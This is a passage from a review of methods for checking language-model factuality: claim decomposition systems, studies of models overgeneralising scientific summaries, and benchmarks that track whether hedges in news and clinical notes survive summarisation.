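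- **Ambiguity** means leaving a vague reference, such as "this event".
- **Over-decomposition** means producing redundant or trivial fragments.
- **Alteration of meaning** means adding or contradicting information.

Their example is a passage about the Russian Su-57 fighter aircraft. The last sentence explains what the aircraft's success will depend on. VeriScore left this sentence out. FActScore's prompt kept it but produced the subclaim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out that this is a factor in the aircraft's success.

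When GPT-4o labelled errors on a larger scale, FActScore's prompt produced far more over-decomposition, while VeriScore tended to omit context. These counts do not measure how often qualifiers were lost, because lost qualifiers have no category of their own. A missing "if" would probably count as an omission, and a missing "may" as an omission or an alteration.

Revising the subclaims can recover some of the accuracy lost by splitting. Hu and colleagues gave a model the list of detected errors and asked it to revise the subclaims. With FActScore's prompt, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting. On a set of political claims, the same revision gained only half a point.

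### Adding context before or after the split

Decontextualisation restores the context that splitting removes, and a system can do either step first. If it splits first, it must then work out which conditions applied to each fragment. If it adds context first, the sentences grow longer, and the splitter may cut off a condition that decontextualisation has just restored.

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze compared ways of splitting answers into subclaims and adding context to them for DnDScore (2025), and found that the choice of method affected the final factuality scores. Gunjal and Durrett found that added details can also make a correct claim fail the check. For example, "The version 4.2 update, released on 3 March, may fix the crash" would fail if the date were wrong, even if the claim about the crash were correct. DnDScore checks the subclaim in light of its added context, without verifying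 the context itself.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares several systems that split answers into claims and introduces a new one, Claimify. Claimify removes unverifiable material from a sentence, resolves ambiguities, and then splits the sentence into claims. If it can't resolve an ambiguity from the context, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids guessing what an ambiguous qualifier applies to, but leaves some claims unchecked.

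The subclaims were judged by three criteria. Entailment requires the answer to entail every subclaim. Coverage requires the subclaims to include all the verifiable information in the answer and leave out the rest. Decontextualisation requires each subclaim to include any context that would change its verdict. All the systems ran on GPT-4o and processed the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot.

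| Method | When it adds context | Entailment | Coverage (F1) | Passed the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | Before and during splitting | 99.0% | 91.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | During splitting | 99.2% | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | After splitting | 96.6% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | During splitting | 89.1% | 86.3% | 78.4% |

DnD is a prompt that splits an answer into subclaims and adds context to them in one step. It produced the most subclaims, but more than one in ten did not follow from the answer. Combining the steps can't be the only cause, since VeriScore also combines them and had the best entailment score. VeriScore scored well partly because it extracted far fewer claims, which also lowered its coverage.

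### Testing whether missing context matters

The context test in the last column compares verdicts instead of judging wording. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, an answer mentions that John Smith expressed support for government regulation during a podcast on electric vehicles. A splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations." The subclaim reads well alone, so the fault becomes visible only when a checker looks for evidence. The checker might find him opposing regulation of healthcare and call the subclaim false.

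For a subclaim *C*, the test has three steps:

1. Write *C*max, a version with as much context as possible, making sure that *C*max entails *C*.
2. Search for evidence for *C* and for *C*max separately.
3. Ask a model whether each version has support, and whether the evidence for *C* also supports *C*max.

If *C* already contains all its context, it passes without further checks. It fails if adding the context would reverse the verdict, which happened for 11.5% of Claimify's subclaims and 13.0% of DnD's with Google as the search engine. It also fails if both versions are supported but the evidence for *C* does not support *C*max, the version with the context added. For example, a page about a designer of buildings might support "Miller has been described as an architect" when the answer was about Stephen Miller as the architect of an immigration policy.

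The test is better at detecting lost scope than lost hedges or conditions, because *C*max must entail *C*. "The update may fix the crash if the cache is cleared" doesn't entail "The update fixes the crash", so the first can't serve as the fuller version of the second. The entailment criterion has to catch this error instead. Claimify's 99% on entailment is encouraging, but it is an average over all subclaims, many of which probably came from sentences with no hedge or condition.

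### Keeping qualifiers attached

Two systems from 2026 try to stop qualifiers from disappearing during the split. TriQua, the system by Liu and colleagues that separates a claim's core from its qualifiers, writes the core as a subject, a relation and an object. Hedges and negations stay inside the relation. Attribution becomes a claim of its own, with the person or organisation as its subject. The sentence about the update would become

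(the update, may fix, the crash) – (condition: the cache is cleared).

Because the core and the condition count separately, the faithful answer about version 4.2 would score 4/4 and the overclaiming one 2/3. A third answer, saying that the update *fixes* the crash if the cache is cleared, would get credit for the condition but not for the core, and would score 3/4. That score fairly reflects how much the answer got right, but a user who needs to know whether the update works might care only that the answer dropped the word "may".

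In their test of splitting quality, Liu and colleagues also require a judge model to fail any subclaim that drops "if", "unless", "might" or "probably", or that turns "most restaurants" into "restaurants". The checker that produces the factuality score has no such instruction and is prompted to ignore minor differences in phrasing. The judge's rule also allows a splitter to drop dates and places if the core assertion stays the same, as when "Alice played for Team B in 2008" loses its year. Dropping the year is safe in that example, but not in a negative statement such as "Alice did not play for Team B in 2008".

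On 200 long GPT-4 answers, the judge found that 98.5% of TriQua's subclaims followed from the text, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers. TriQua's subclaims could be understood on their own less often than VeriScore's (95.4% against 98.0%). On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore and 0.085 for RefChecker. These gains are small, and biographies are not a demanding test of how well a method handles conditions.

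In a further test, the checker was given evidence for short, difficult claims, so it didn't need to search. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, TriQua reached an F1 score of 85.9%, compared with 83.6% for VeriScore, 81.1% for RefChecker and 86.2% for checking the claims whole. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap between TriQua and whole-claim checking widened to four points. Keeping the qualifiers therefore recovered much of the performance lost by splitting, but did not make splitting better than checking claims whole.

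In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) prompt the splitter to keep the original modality and reporting verb, and never to present a reported intention as an event. One claim in their data begins "Facebook post Says" and dates a set of photographs to the 1918 flu pandemic. CREDENCE's prompt kept this attribution, which FActScore's prompt had weakened. Keeping it is clearly right when checking faithfulness to a source, but it can mislead a check of truth, because it can be true that a post said something even when what it said is false.

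CREDENCE enforces this rule only through the prompt. Tran and colleagues measure whether reporting verbs are kept, using a list of 27 that includes "said", "denied" and "suggested", and report scores of 0.95 to 0.97. But the program that inspects the subclaims checks only whether each contains a single assertion, whether names and numbers are kept, and whether any subclaims repeat each other. The first check flags adverbial clauses such as "if the cache is cleared", so it may even cause conditions to be lost. If the repair step split the sentence there, as its description implies, it would produce "The update may fix the crash" and "The cache is cleared", which states the condition as a fact.

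The fact-checking results are nevertheless better than with FActScore's prompt. Tran and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to split answers into claims, and a further-trained version of the same model to check them.

| Dataset | No splitting | CREDENCE | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (public health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
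| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

The size of the gain on SciFact should be interpreted cautiously because 124 of the 188 claims were false. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 66%, well above the 54.1% without splitting. The paper also gives two different rules for combining verdicts. In one place it takes the majority verdict, and in another it rejects the whole claim if any subclaim is refuted. The second rule favours rejection, which helps on a dataset where most claims are false. None of the five comparisons isolates the effect of keeping reporting verbs. The full procedure took 26.5 seconds per example, a third longer than a single splitting step.

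### Small subclaims or whole sentences

The main argument for small subclaims is that they make errors easier to locate. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a sentence states that a gene variant increases two substances or processes linked to Alzheimer's disease and causes certain neurons to degenerate. The evidence supports the first two parts but shows that the variant *delays* the degeneration. The checker accepted the sentence as a whole but rejected the third part once the sentence was split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly reports that when its splitter left several assertions together, the checker tended to accept them all on partial evidence.

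Checking small pieces can also reveal overclaims that human annotators missed. Liu and colleagues examined 50 claims that TriQua rejected, although the dataset labelled them as supported and whole-claim checking accepted them. They judged that 23 of the claims were flawed, for instance by an overclaim, a wrong scope or an unsupported modifier, that TriQua had been too strict on 20 others, and that the splitting had gone wrong in only four. If those judgements are right, TriQua's measured disadvantage is partly due to labelling errors. Splitting errors may also often be harmless. In a small sample of answers to veterinary questions, *VetScore* (2026) found them mostly minor, with only three items changing by more than 0.1 points.

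However, splitting has no natural stopping point, so Metropolitansky and Larson dropped the requirement that claims be as small as possible. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into a claim about each state, but it could be split further to give "California exists". The best size also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some checkers performed better on subclaims of a different size from those a standard splitter produced.

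The benefit also depends on what evidence comes with each subclaim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into subclaims and had annotators mark the evidence for each one. Checking the claims whole gave an F1 score of 0.56. Splitting them raised the score to 0.63 when each subclaim came with its own evidence. When every subclaim came with all the evidence for the original claim, the score was 0.59, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In both cases the model also received the correct verdict on each subclaim, which a real system would not have. Without those verdicts, the score was only 0.55, even when each subclaim came with its own evidence. A system that checks every subclaim in a summary against the whole source document uses the less effective arrangement,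 and it must also work out the verdicts itself.

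## Research summaries coded against the original papers

People can also check a summary by reading it beside the original paper and recording, by fixed rules, whether its conclusion goes further than the paper's. This doesn't require splitting the summary into subclaims. Researchers coded press releases and news stories this way years before anyone applied the method to language models, so there is some evidence of how often human writers overstate research.

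### Press releases, news and tweets

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the corresponding journal articles and 668 news stories. Among releases with advice to compare, 40% gave more direct advice than the article. Among releases about correlational studies, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the article, on a scale that runs from "associated with" through "might increase" to "increases". Among releases about studies of animals, cells or simulations, 36% drew a stronger conclusion about humans. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

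A replication study by Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) found rates of 51%, 27% and 21% in press releases from 2014 and 2015. They had doubts about the figure for advice because the rules could count a warning as exaggeration. An example is a warning not to eat too much chocolate in a release that linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease. They also cite a finding that readers do not consistently distinguish "associated with" from "linked to" or "might increase", so a coder can record a change in wording that makes no difference to readers.

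Causal overstatement may have become rarer once the problem was well known. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that it fell from 28% of releases in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner's paper came out, but the fall could have other causes.

In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired about 800 findings from papers with reports of the same findings in science news or on Twitter. Annotators with a degree in a relevant field judged which version was more general. In one pair, a finding about fathers and adolescents had become a claim about parents and kids. The report was more general in 49% of pairs (42.5% for news and 67.4% for tweets) and more certain in about a third. But 28.5% of the news reports were more specific than the paper. Annotators agreed only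 weakly about generality, with an average kappa of 0.20, so the rates for generality are rough.

### How the model summaries were coded

Peters and Chin-Yee applied this method to language models. They took the 25 most recent research abstracts, counting back from December 2023, from each of eight journals. Four were general medical journals (*The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and four covered many fields, including *Nature* and *Science*. They added 100 full-length articles on clinical studies from the medical journals, each of which also had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that specialists write for other clinicians.

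Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and some of them wrote another 600 of the full articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Claude 2 were in wide use when the project began in January 2024. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the other six in March 2025. For the abstracts, they used three prompts:

- a plain request for a summary
- a "systematic" prompt containing the words "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in earlier research
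- an "accuracy" prompt telling the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Two experts then coded the originals and the summaries using preregistered criteria. They checked each text's statements of results for generics, present-tense claims and recommendations. They coded a text as "generalized" if they found any of these and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, far above the 0.20 in Wührl and colleagues' study, partly because it is easier to agree on whether a verb is in the present tense than on which of two sentences claims more. The paper mentions blinding only for the third coder, so the other two may have known which texts a model had written.

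### Results by model

The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. Each figure is the number of summaries with such a conclusion, minus 20. Because there are 100 abstracts, the figures are also differences in percentage points.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14 | +17 | +26 |
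| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +30 | +36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | +21 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | +31 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +20 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |

Llama 3.3 broadened claims the most. Peters and Chin-Yee give its range as 69 to 73 points, which omits its result of 56 with the step-by-step prompt. With the plain prompt, it broadened the claims in 71 abstracts and narrowed them in two, for a net change of 69. Since 20 abstracts were already generalized, only 80 could be broadened, and Llama broadened nearly nine in ten of them.

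The Claude models' net figures ranged from −1 to 20, and none differed significantly from the abstracts. A net figure near zero can result from changes in both directions. On the full set of 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13.

Peters and Chin-Yee count six of the ten models as significantly more prone to generalized conclusions than the abstracts. But the p-value for one of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, is 0.047, which is above the 0.025 threshold they had lowered to because they ran several tests. Only five models meet that threshold.

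Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. Within each family, the table mostly supports this. The plain-prompt figure rises from 31 to 69 for Llama and from −1 to 20 for Claude. For successive OpenAI models it rises from 14 to 30 to 45, then drops to 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. But DeepSeek, one of the new models, did slightly better with the plain prompt than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters reward confident, broadly useful answers during training, and that models learn to give them. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a preview release and may have had less of this training. However, ChatGPT-4.5 is only one model, and the study did not test the explanation.

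The result is also more specific to medicine than the paper's title suggests. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 contained a generalized conclusion, and only 20 of those were medical. The other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, so few of those abstracts could be broadened further. For the four older models with the plain prompt, subtracting the medical results from the totals gives a net change of between −5 and +3 on the multidisciplinary abstracts. The newer models summarised only medical texts. Almost all of the measured effect therefore comes from medical journals, which tend to report results in the past tense.

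### Reading the odds ratios

Most of the paper's comparisons are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Among the medical abstracts, 20% had a generalized conclusion, so the odds were

0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

With the plain prompt, 89% of Llama 3.3's summaries had one, so the odds were

0.89 / 0.11 ≈ 8.1.

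The rise of 69 percentage points gives an odds ratio of 8.1 / 0.25, or about 32, although the proportion grew only about 4.5 times. The two figures differ so much because odds grow without limit as a proportion approaches 100%.

Peters and Chin-Yee's own odds ratio for Llama is 39 because their regression also accounts for the prompt, the temperature and the particular abstract. They describe this as a tendency 39 times greater, which cannot be true of proportions, since 39 times 20% is far more than 100%. For all models together, the odds ratio was 2.

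### Comparison with expert summaries

For the full-length articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the *Journal Watch* summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect. This is good evidence that people can summarise a clinical trial for busy readers without making its conclusions more general.

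The pooled odds ratio of 4.85 is larger than the ratio between the percentages. If 30% of the expert summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, it would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice as many. Results also varied widely between models. The coefficients in the paper's regression table correspond to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six batches of summaries came from some form of GPT-4 Turbo, and none came from Claude or Llama.

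News coverage of this result left out some of these limits. In *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Live Science reported that, across 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. But the comparison with experts used only the 600 article summaries, none of them by Llama, and "five times" is the odds ratio. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, put the rate of "inaccurate conclusions" at up to 73%. That figure was for one model with one prompt, and the coders had not judged whether any conclusion was accurate.

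*Journal Watch* is also a demanding comparison, because its summaries are written by clinicians for clinicians. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that press officers and marketing departments, who have reasons to promote a finding, might generalise more. Sumner's and Wührl's rates suggest that they are right, but those rates cannot be compared with the models' scores because each study counted different things. To find out whether chatbots are worse than press offices, someone would have to code press releases for tense, generics and recommendations.

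### Temperature and prompts

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, the odds that a summary contained a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half of the summaries at 0.7 had such a conclusion, about 19% of those at 0 would. Only 400 of the summaries used temperature 0, and people using an ordinary chat window usually can't change the setting.

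Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the plain prompt (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall. Results varied widely between models. With the accuracy prompt, DeepSeek rose from 26 points above the abstracts to 67, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 11 to 4.

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies might make a model more likely to produce them, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one. Summary length, which the regression did not adjust for, could also explain the result. One present-tense statement is enough to classify a whole summary as generalized, so a prompt that leads to longer summaries gives each one more chances to be classified that way. If every statement of a result had a one-in-five chance of being in the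 present tense, 36% of summaries with two statements would count as generalized, and 67% of those with five.

### Whether the present tense broadens a claim

Much depends on the tense marker. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee list how many summaries moved from past to present tense, and the number equals the total number of overgeneralisations under every prompt. With the plain prompt, for example, it is 23 and 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41 and 41 for GPT-4 Turbo. This follows almost automatically from the definitions, since a generic has to be in the present tense and a recommendation nearly always is. In practice, then, the main score records whether a text that reported its results entirely in the past tense has acquired a present-tense claim. (More summaries gained a generic than gained a present-tense claim in most conditions, but some of those came from abstracts that already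 counted as generalized.)

Some of the tense changes in the paper's randomly selected examples clearly broaden the claim. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats each day than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns a finding of no significant difference among the trial's participants into a general claim about coffee. In another example, aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin within 90 days of hip or knee surgery. Llama 3.3 changed the tense and also omitted the 90-day limit, concluding that enoxaparin "is more effective" at preventing clots.

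Other cases are less clear. An abstract on weight-loss surgery stated that, among adults with obesity, surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek kept the comparison and the restriction to adults with obesity but changed the tense, writing, "The study concluded that bariatric surgery is associated with" a lower incidence. The coders marked this as too broad. Read strictly, the sentence attributes a general conclusion to investigators who reported only what they had observed, but its opening words identify the claim as one study's finding. The past tense would also have been ambiguous, because English speakers often put a general statement into the past after "the study concluded that" simply to match "concluded". "Surgery was associated with fewer cancers" can therefore mean the same as DeepSeek's version.

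It is also debatable which statements should get the recommendation marker. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" to prevent further heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary advised doctors to consider the diet, which goes slightly further. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broader claims often came with "suggests" or "may", and they count these claims too. That is consistent, because a tentative claim can still cover too many people, but it means that their figures don't measure certainty inflation.

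The markers also miss changes that matter more than tense. In a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional favourable factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns a correlation into a cause, which Sumner's scale would have detected. If the model had written "lowered the risk", the conclusion could have been coded as restricted. So could a past-tense summary that replaced "fathers" with "parents", or left out the dose and duration of a treatment.

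So the score can be too high where only the grammar changed and too low where a summary dropped a limit in a way that is easy to miss. One of the paper's recommendations is that developers add a hidden instruction to summarise studies in the past tense, which would almost certainly improve the score. But a past-tense summary such as "In youths with type 2 diabetes, dulaglutide was effective and safe" still makes a claim about safety that the investigators did not make.

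### When a broader conclusion is justified

Matt Grawitch raises a different objection in the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. He accepts that the models departed from the wording of the abstracts but doubts that they exaggerated. In his view, abstracts are unusually cautious, whereas scientists routinely generalise in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. He argues that without an account of which extensions are reasonable, the study measures how closely summaries follow a text and cannot show that models distort the evidence.

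Peters and Chin-Yee agree that some broad conclusions are justified and that the public wants to know what a result means for them now. But they reply that when a user has asked only for a summary of a source, the source sets the standard. The investigators may have avoided a broader claim because their evidence did not support it, and somebody who reads only the summary cannot tell that the model has added one. This seems right for such requests. A summary can mention other trials, but it should not present a conclusion that depends on them as the conclusion of the trial being summarized.

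Grawitch's description of abstracts may also be wrong for the fields in question. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If that holds for medicine, a model that broadens an abstract's claim is often broadening the strongest version of the finding in the paper. However, Thelwall measured the strength of claims rather than their scope, and relied on a model's judgement.

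*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers some evidence about where the extra breadth comes from. Language models rated scientific generics higher than either laypeople or scientists did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge or consensus. A model that does this might also broaden a conclusion when summarizing a paper because other research supports it. Even if the broader conclusion were correct, the summary would hide the difference between a well-established finding and the result of a single surprising trial, for which the original wording matters most.

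Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that researchers extend findings beyond their samples automatically and often without noticing. If so, some of the 88 multidisciplinary abstracts with generalized conclusions were already too broad, and a model that copied them exactly would still be scored as faithful.

### Newer models

All ten models are now old, and there appears to be no direct replication on their successors. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably produce the generalisations. He calls this result anecdotal, and a single article about overgeneralisation is an odd test case.

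The closest systematic evidence comes from Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett's October 2026 study of long research reports. Their judge model scored each main conclusion from 1 to 5 against evidence from the documents the report cited, with 3 or more meaning the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence. On their largest set of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts at that level, so the differences between systems are more informative than the rates.

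Models evidently still overstate claims, though this task differs from summarising one abstract. The Claude models stayed closest to the abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but here they did worse than both OpenAI models. Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to use Claude for science summaries may therefore not apply to newer versions or to longer reports.

The models in this study also often cited pages they had not opened. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Both relied on search results for the rest, so they may have missed limits stated in the body of a paper. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full documents and, separately, told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence.

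| Share of conclusions scored 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone helped Luna much, but together they more than halved the share of overstated conclusions for both models. Unlike the accuracy prompt in 2025, the instructions did not make overstatement worse, though the wording and the models were also different. Given the full text of every document but no further instruction, Sonnet 5 still overstated about half of its conclusions, according to the judge.

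## Benchmarks that follow each uncertainty phrase from source to output

Peters and Chin-Yee gave each summary a single code, so their results can't show what happened to a particular "may" or "if". A finer method is to mark every expression of uncertainty in the source and look for each one in the output.

### GPT-4's summaries of news and blogs

Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, made an early attempt to follow uncertainty phrases from source to summary. They took 150 articles of 600 to 700 words from an education news site and a blog about habits, and had GPT-4 summarise each in at most 200 words. GPT-4 then labelled each uncertainty expression in the articles and summaries as one of five types.

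| Type | Example | Labels in articles | Labels in summaries | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | "It may be raining" | 795 | 356 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Investigation | "We examined the role of…" | 221 | 97 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Doxastic (belief) | "He believes that the Earth is flat" | 197 | 89 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Dynamic | "I have to go" | 163 | 55 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Condition | "If it rains, we'll stay in" | 49 | 35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
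| All | | 1,425 | 632 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

For each labelled clause in a summary, a program found the most similar passage in the article. The label matched if that passage carried the same type of label. Precision is the share of the summary's labels that matched, and recall compares those matches with the labels in the corresponding passages. Only 30% of the articles' 1,425 labels had a match, but the summaries were less than a quarter as long. GPT-4's summaries contained more uncertainty expressions per thousand words than the articles did, about 27 against 15, though a third of those in the summaries had no counterpart of the same type in the matching passage.

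Conditions scored worst, perhaps partly because of the scoring rules. A passage with labels of two different types counted as no match, so a faithful summary of "If it rains, the game may be cancelled" would score zero. Conditions often appear beside words like "may", so this rule probably lowered their scores the most. The rules could also miss errors. A summary that changed "may" to "probably" would pass because both words are epistemic.

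The labels were also unreliable. Two linguists checked 15 articles and found that 58.8% of GPT-4's labels were correct. After GPT-4 received their corrections, it reached 100% on the same 15 articles but only about 80% on two new ones. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks use the same basic method.

### A benchmark of clinical notes

The clinical benchmark by Du and colleagues grades each hedge by strength, and it uses written rules to find the hedges so that no language model helps create the test. It contains 1,200 documents, 200 from each of six kinds: three sections of hospital discharge summaries, two sections of radiology reports, and whole pathology reports. A program searched them for about 90 listed cues and identified the medical term that each cue modified, which produced 9,184 pairs of cue and term at five levels of strength.

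| Level | Typical cues | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 | 35% |
| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 | 23% |
| Possible | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 | 29% |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 | 5% |
| Not asserted | "rule out", "workup for" | 706 | 8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each used these documents to write a short handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Each task had a plain prompt and a "guarded" one, which told the model to add nothing, not to turn hedged statements into definite ones, and to stay as close as possible to the original meaning and level of detail.

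Du and colleagues define five rates. If *S* is the set of all pairs and *S*₊ the set of pairs whose target appears in the output, the *target retained rate* is |*S*₊| / |*S*|. The other four rates are shares of *S*₊:

- the *uncertainty retained rate*, for targets still at the same level
- the *certainty assertion rate*, for targets that lost their cue and became definite assertions
- the *partial certainty rate*, for targets that moved towards certainty without becoming definite
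- the *over-hedging rate*, for targets that moved away from certainty.

To find how many of the original pairs came through intact, one has to multiply the first two rates. For Haiku's summaries with the plain prompt, this gives

0.5525 × 0.4332 ≈ 0.24,

and with the guarded prompt

0.6779 × 0.6251 ≈ 0.42.

In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for the plain prompt and the second for the guarded one.

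| Task and model | Targets kept | Of these, same level | Of these, stated as definite | Intact, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% | 24% → 42% |
| Summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% | 23% → 39% |
| Summary, gpt-oss-120b | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% | 24% → 33% |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% | 11% → 16% |
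| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% | 18% → 22% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 18% → 24% |

Haiku kept 24% of the targets intact, but many of the other 76% were omitted rather than misstated. It left out 45% of the targets, which is often what a short summary should do. The more serious problem is that it turned 23% of all pairs into definite assertions with the plain prompt (0.5525 × 0.4190) and 17% with the guarded one. With the plain prompt, Haiku stated about as many findings too definitely as it reported correctly.

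Across all models and both tasks, 38% to 45% of the retained targets became definite assertions under the plain prompts. The guarded prompt lowered this rate by 5 to 17 percentage points in every case. It isn't clear which part of the prompt helped, because it combined an instruction about hedges with one about level of detail, and the second alone could have produced longer summaries with more of the original wording.

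BERTScore, the similarity measure used for some decontextualisation systems, barely reflects these differences. Every condition scored between 82% and 86.5%. Gemini's plain summaries scored 84.65% and gpt-oss-120b's guarded summaries scored 84.64%, although Gemini's kept only 46% of retained targets at the right level, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-120b's.

### Recognising a hedge and keeping it

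One explanation for the losses is that models don't understand the hedges. To test this, Du and colleagues gave Gemini 500 short snippets, 100 from each certainty level, with definitions of the levels. They asked Gemini to quote the words that showed how certain the writer was about a named target, and then choose the level. It chose correctly for 78.4% of the snippets. It did best on "certain absent", with an F1 score of 94.6%, and worst on "possible", with 67.0%. When asked to put several snippets in order of certainty, it got the whole order right for 86% of pairs but only 48% of groups of five.

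The same model had kept only 46% of retained targets at the right level of uncertainty in its plain summaries. Du and colleagues conclude that Gemini can usually recognise uncertainty but gives it low priority when producing brief, fluent text. The improvement with the guarded prompt supports this, since a model that couldn't tell "likely" from "possible" would gain little from an instruction to preserve the difference.

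However, the direct test was much easier because it pointed Gemini to one target in a short snippet, whereas the documents averaged 572 words and contained seven or eight pairs each. The two percentages also come from different mixtures of levels. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of tracking many qualifiers at once, and part from how the summaries were scored.

### How reliable the rates are

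The first source of error is the benchmark. Two of its authors, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and found the program had extracted 82% of them correctly. The list of cues is also inconsistent. "Possible" and "could be" appear under both "possible" and "not asserted", and "suspicious for" counts as "probable" in the main text but "possible" in the appendix. Some apparent shifts between neighbouring levels may therefore be artefacts. Belem and colleagues avoid this problem in their rewriting experiments by comparing the certainty of sentences in pairs.

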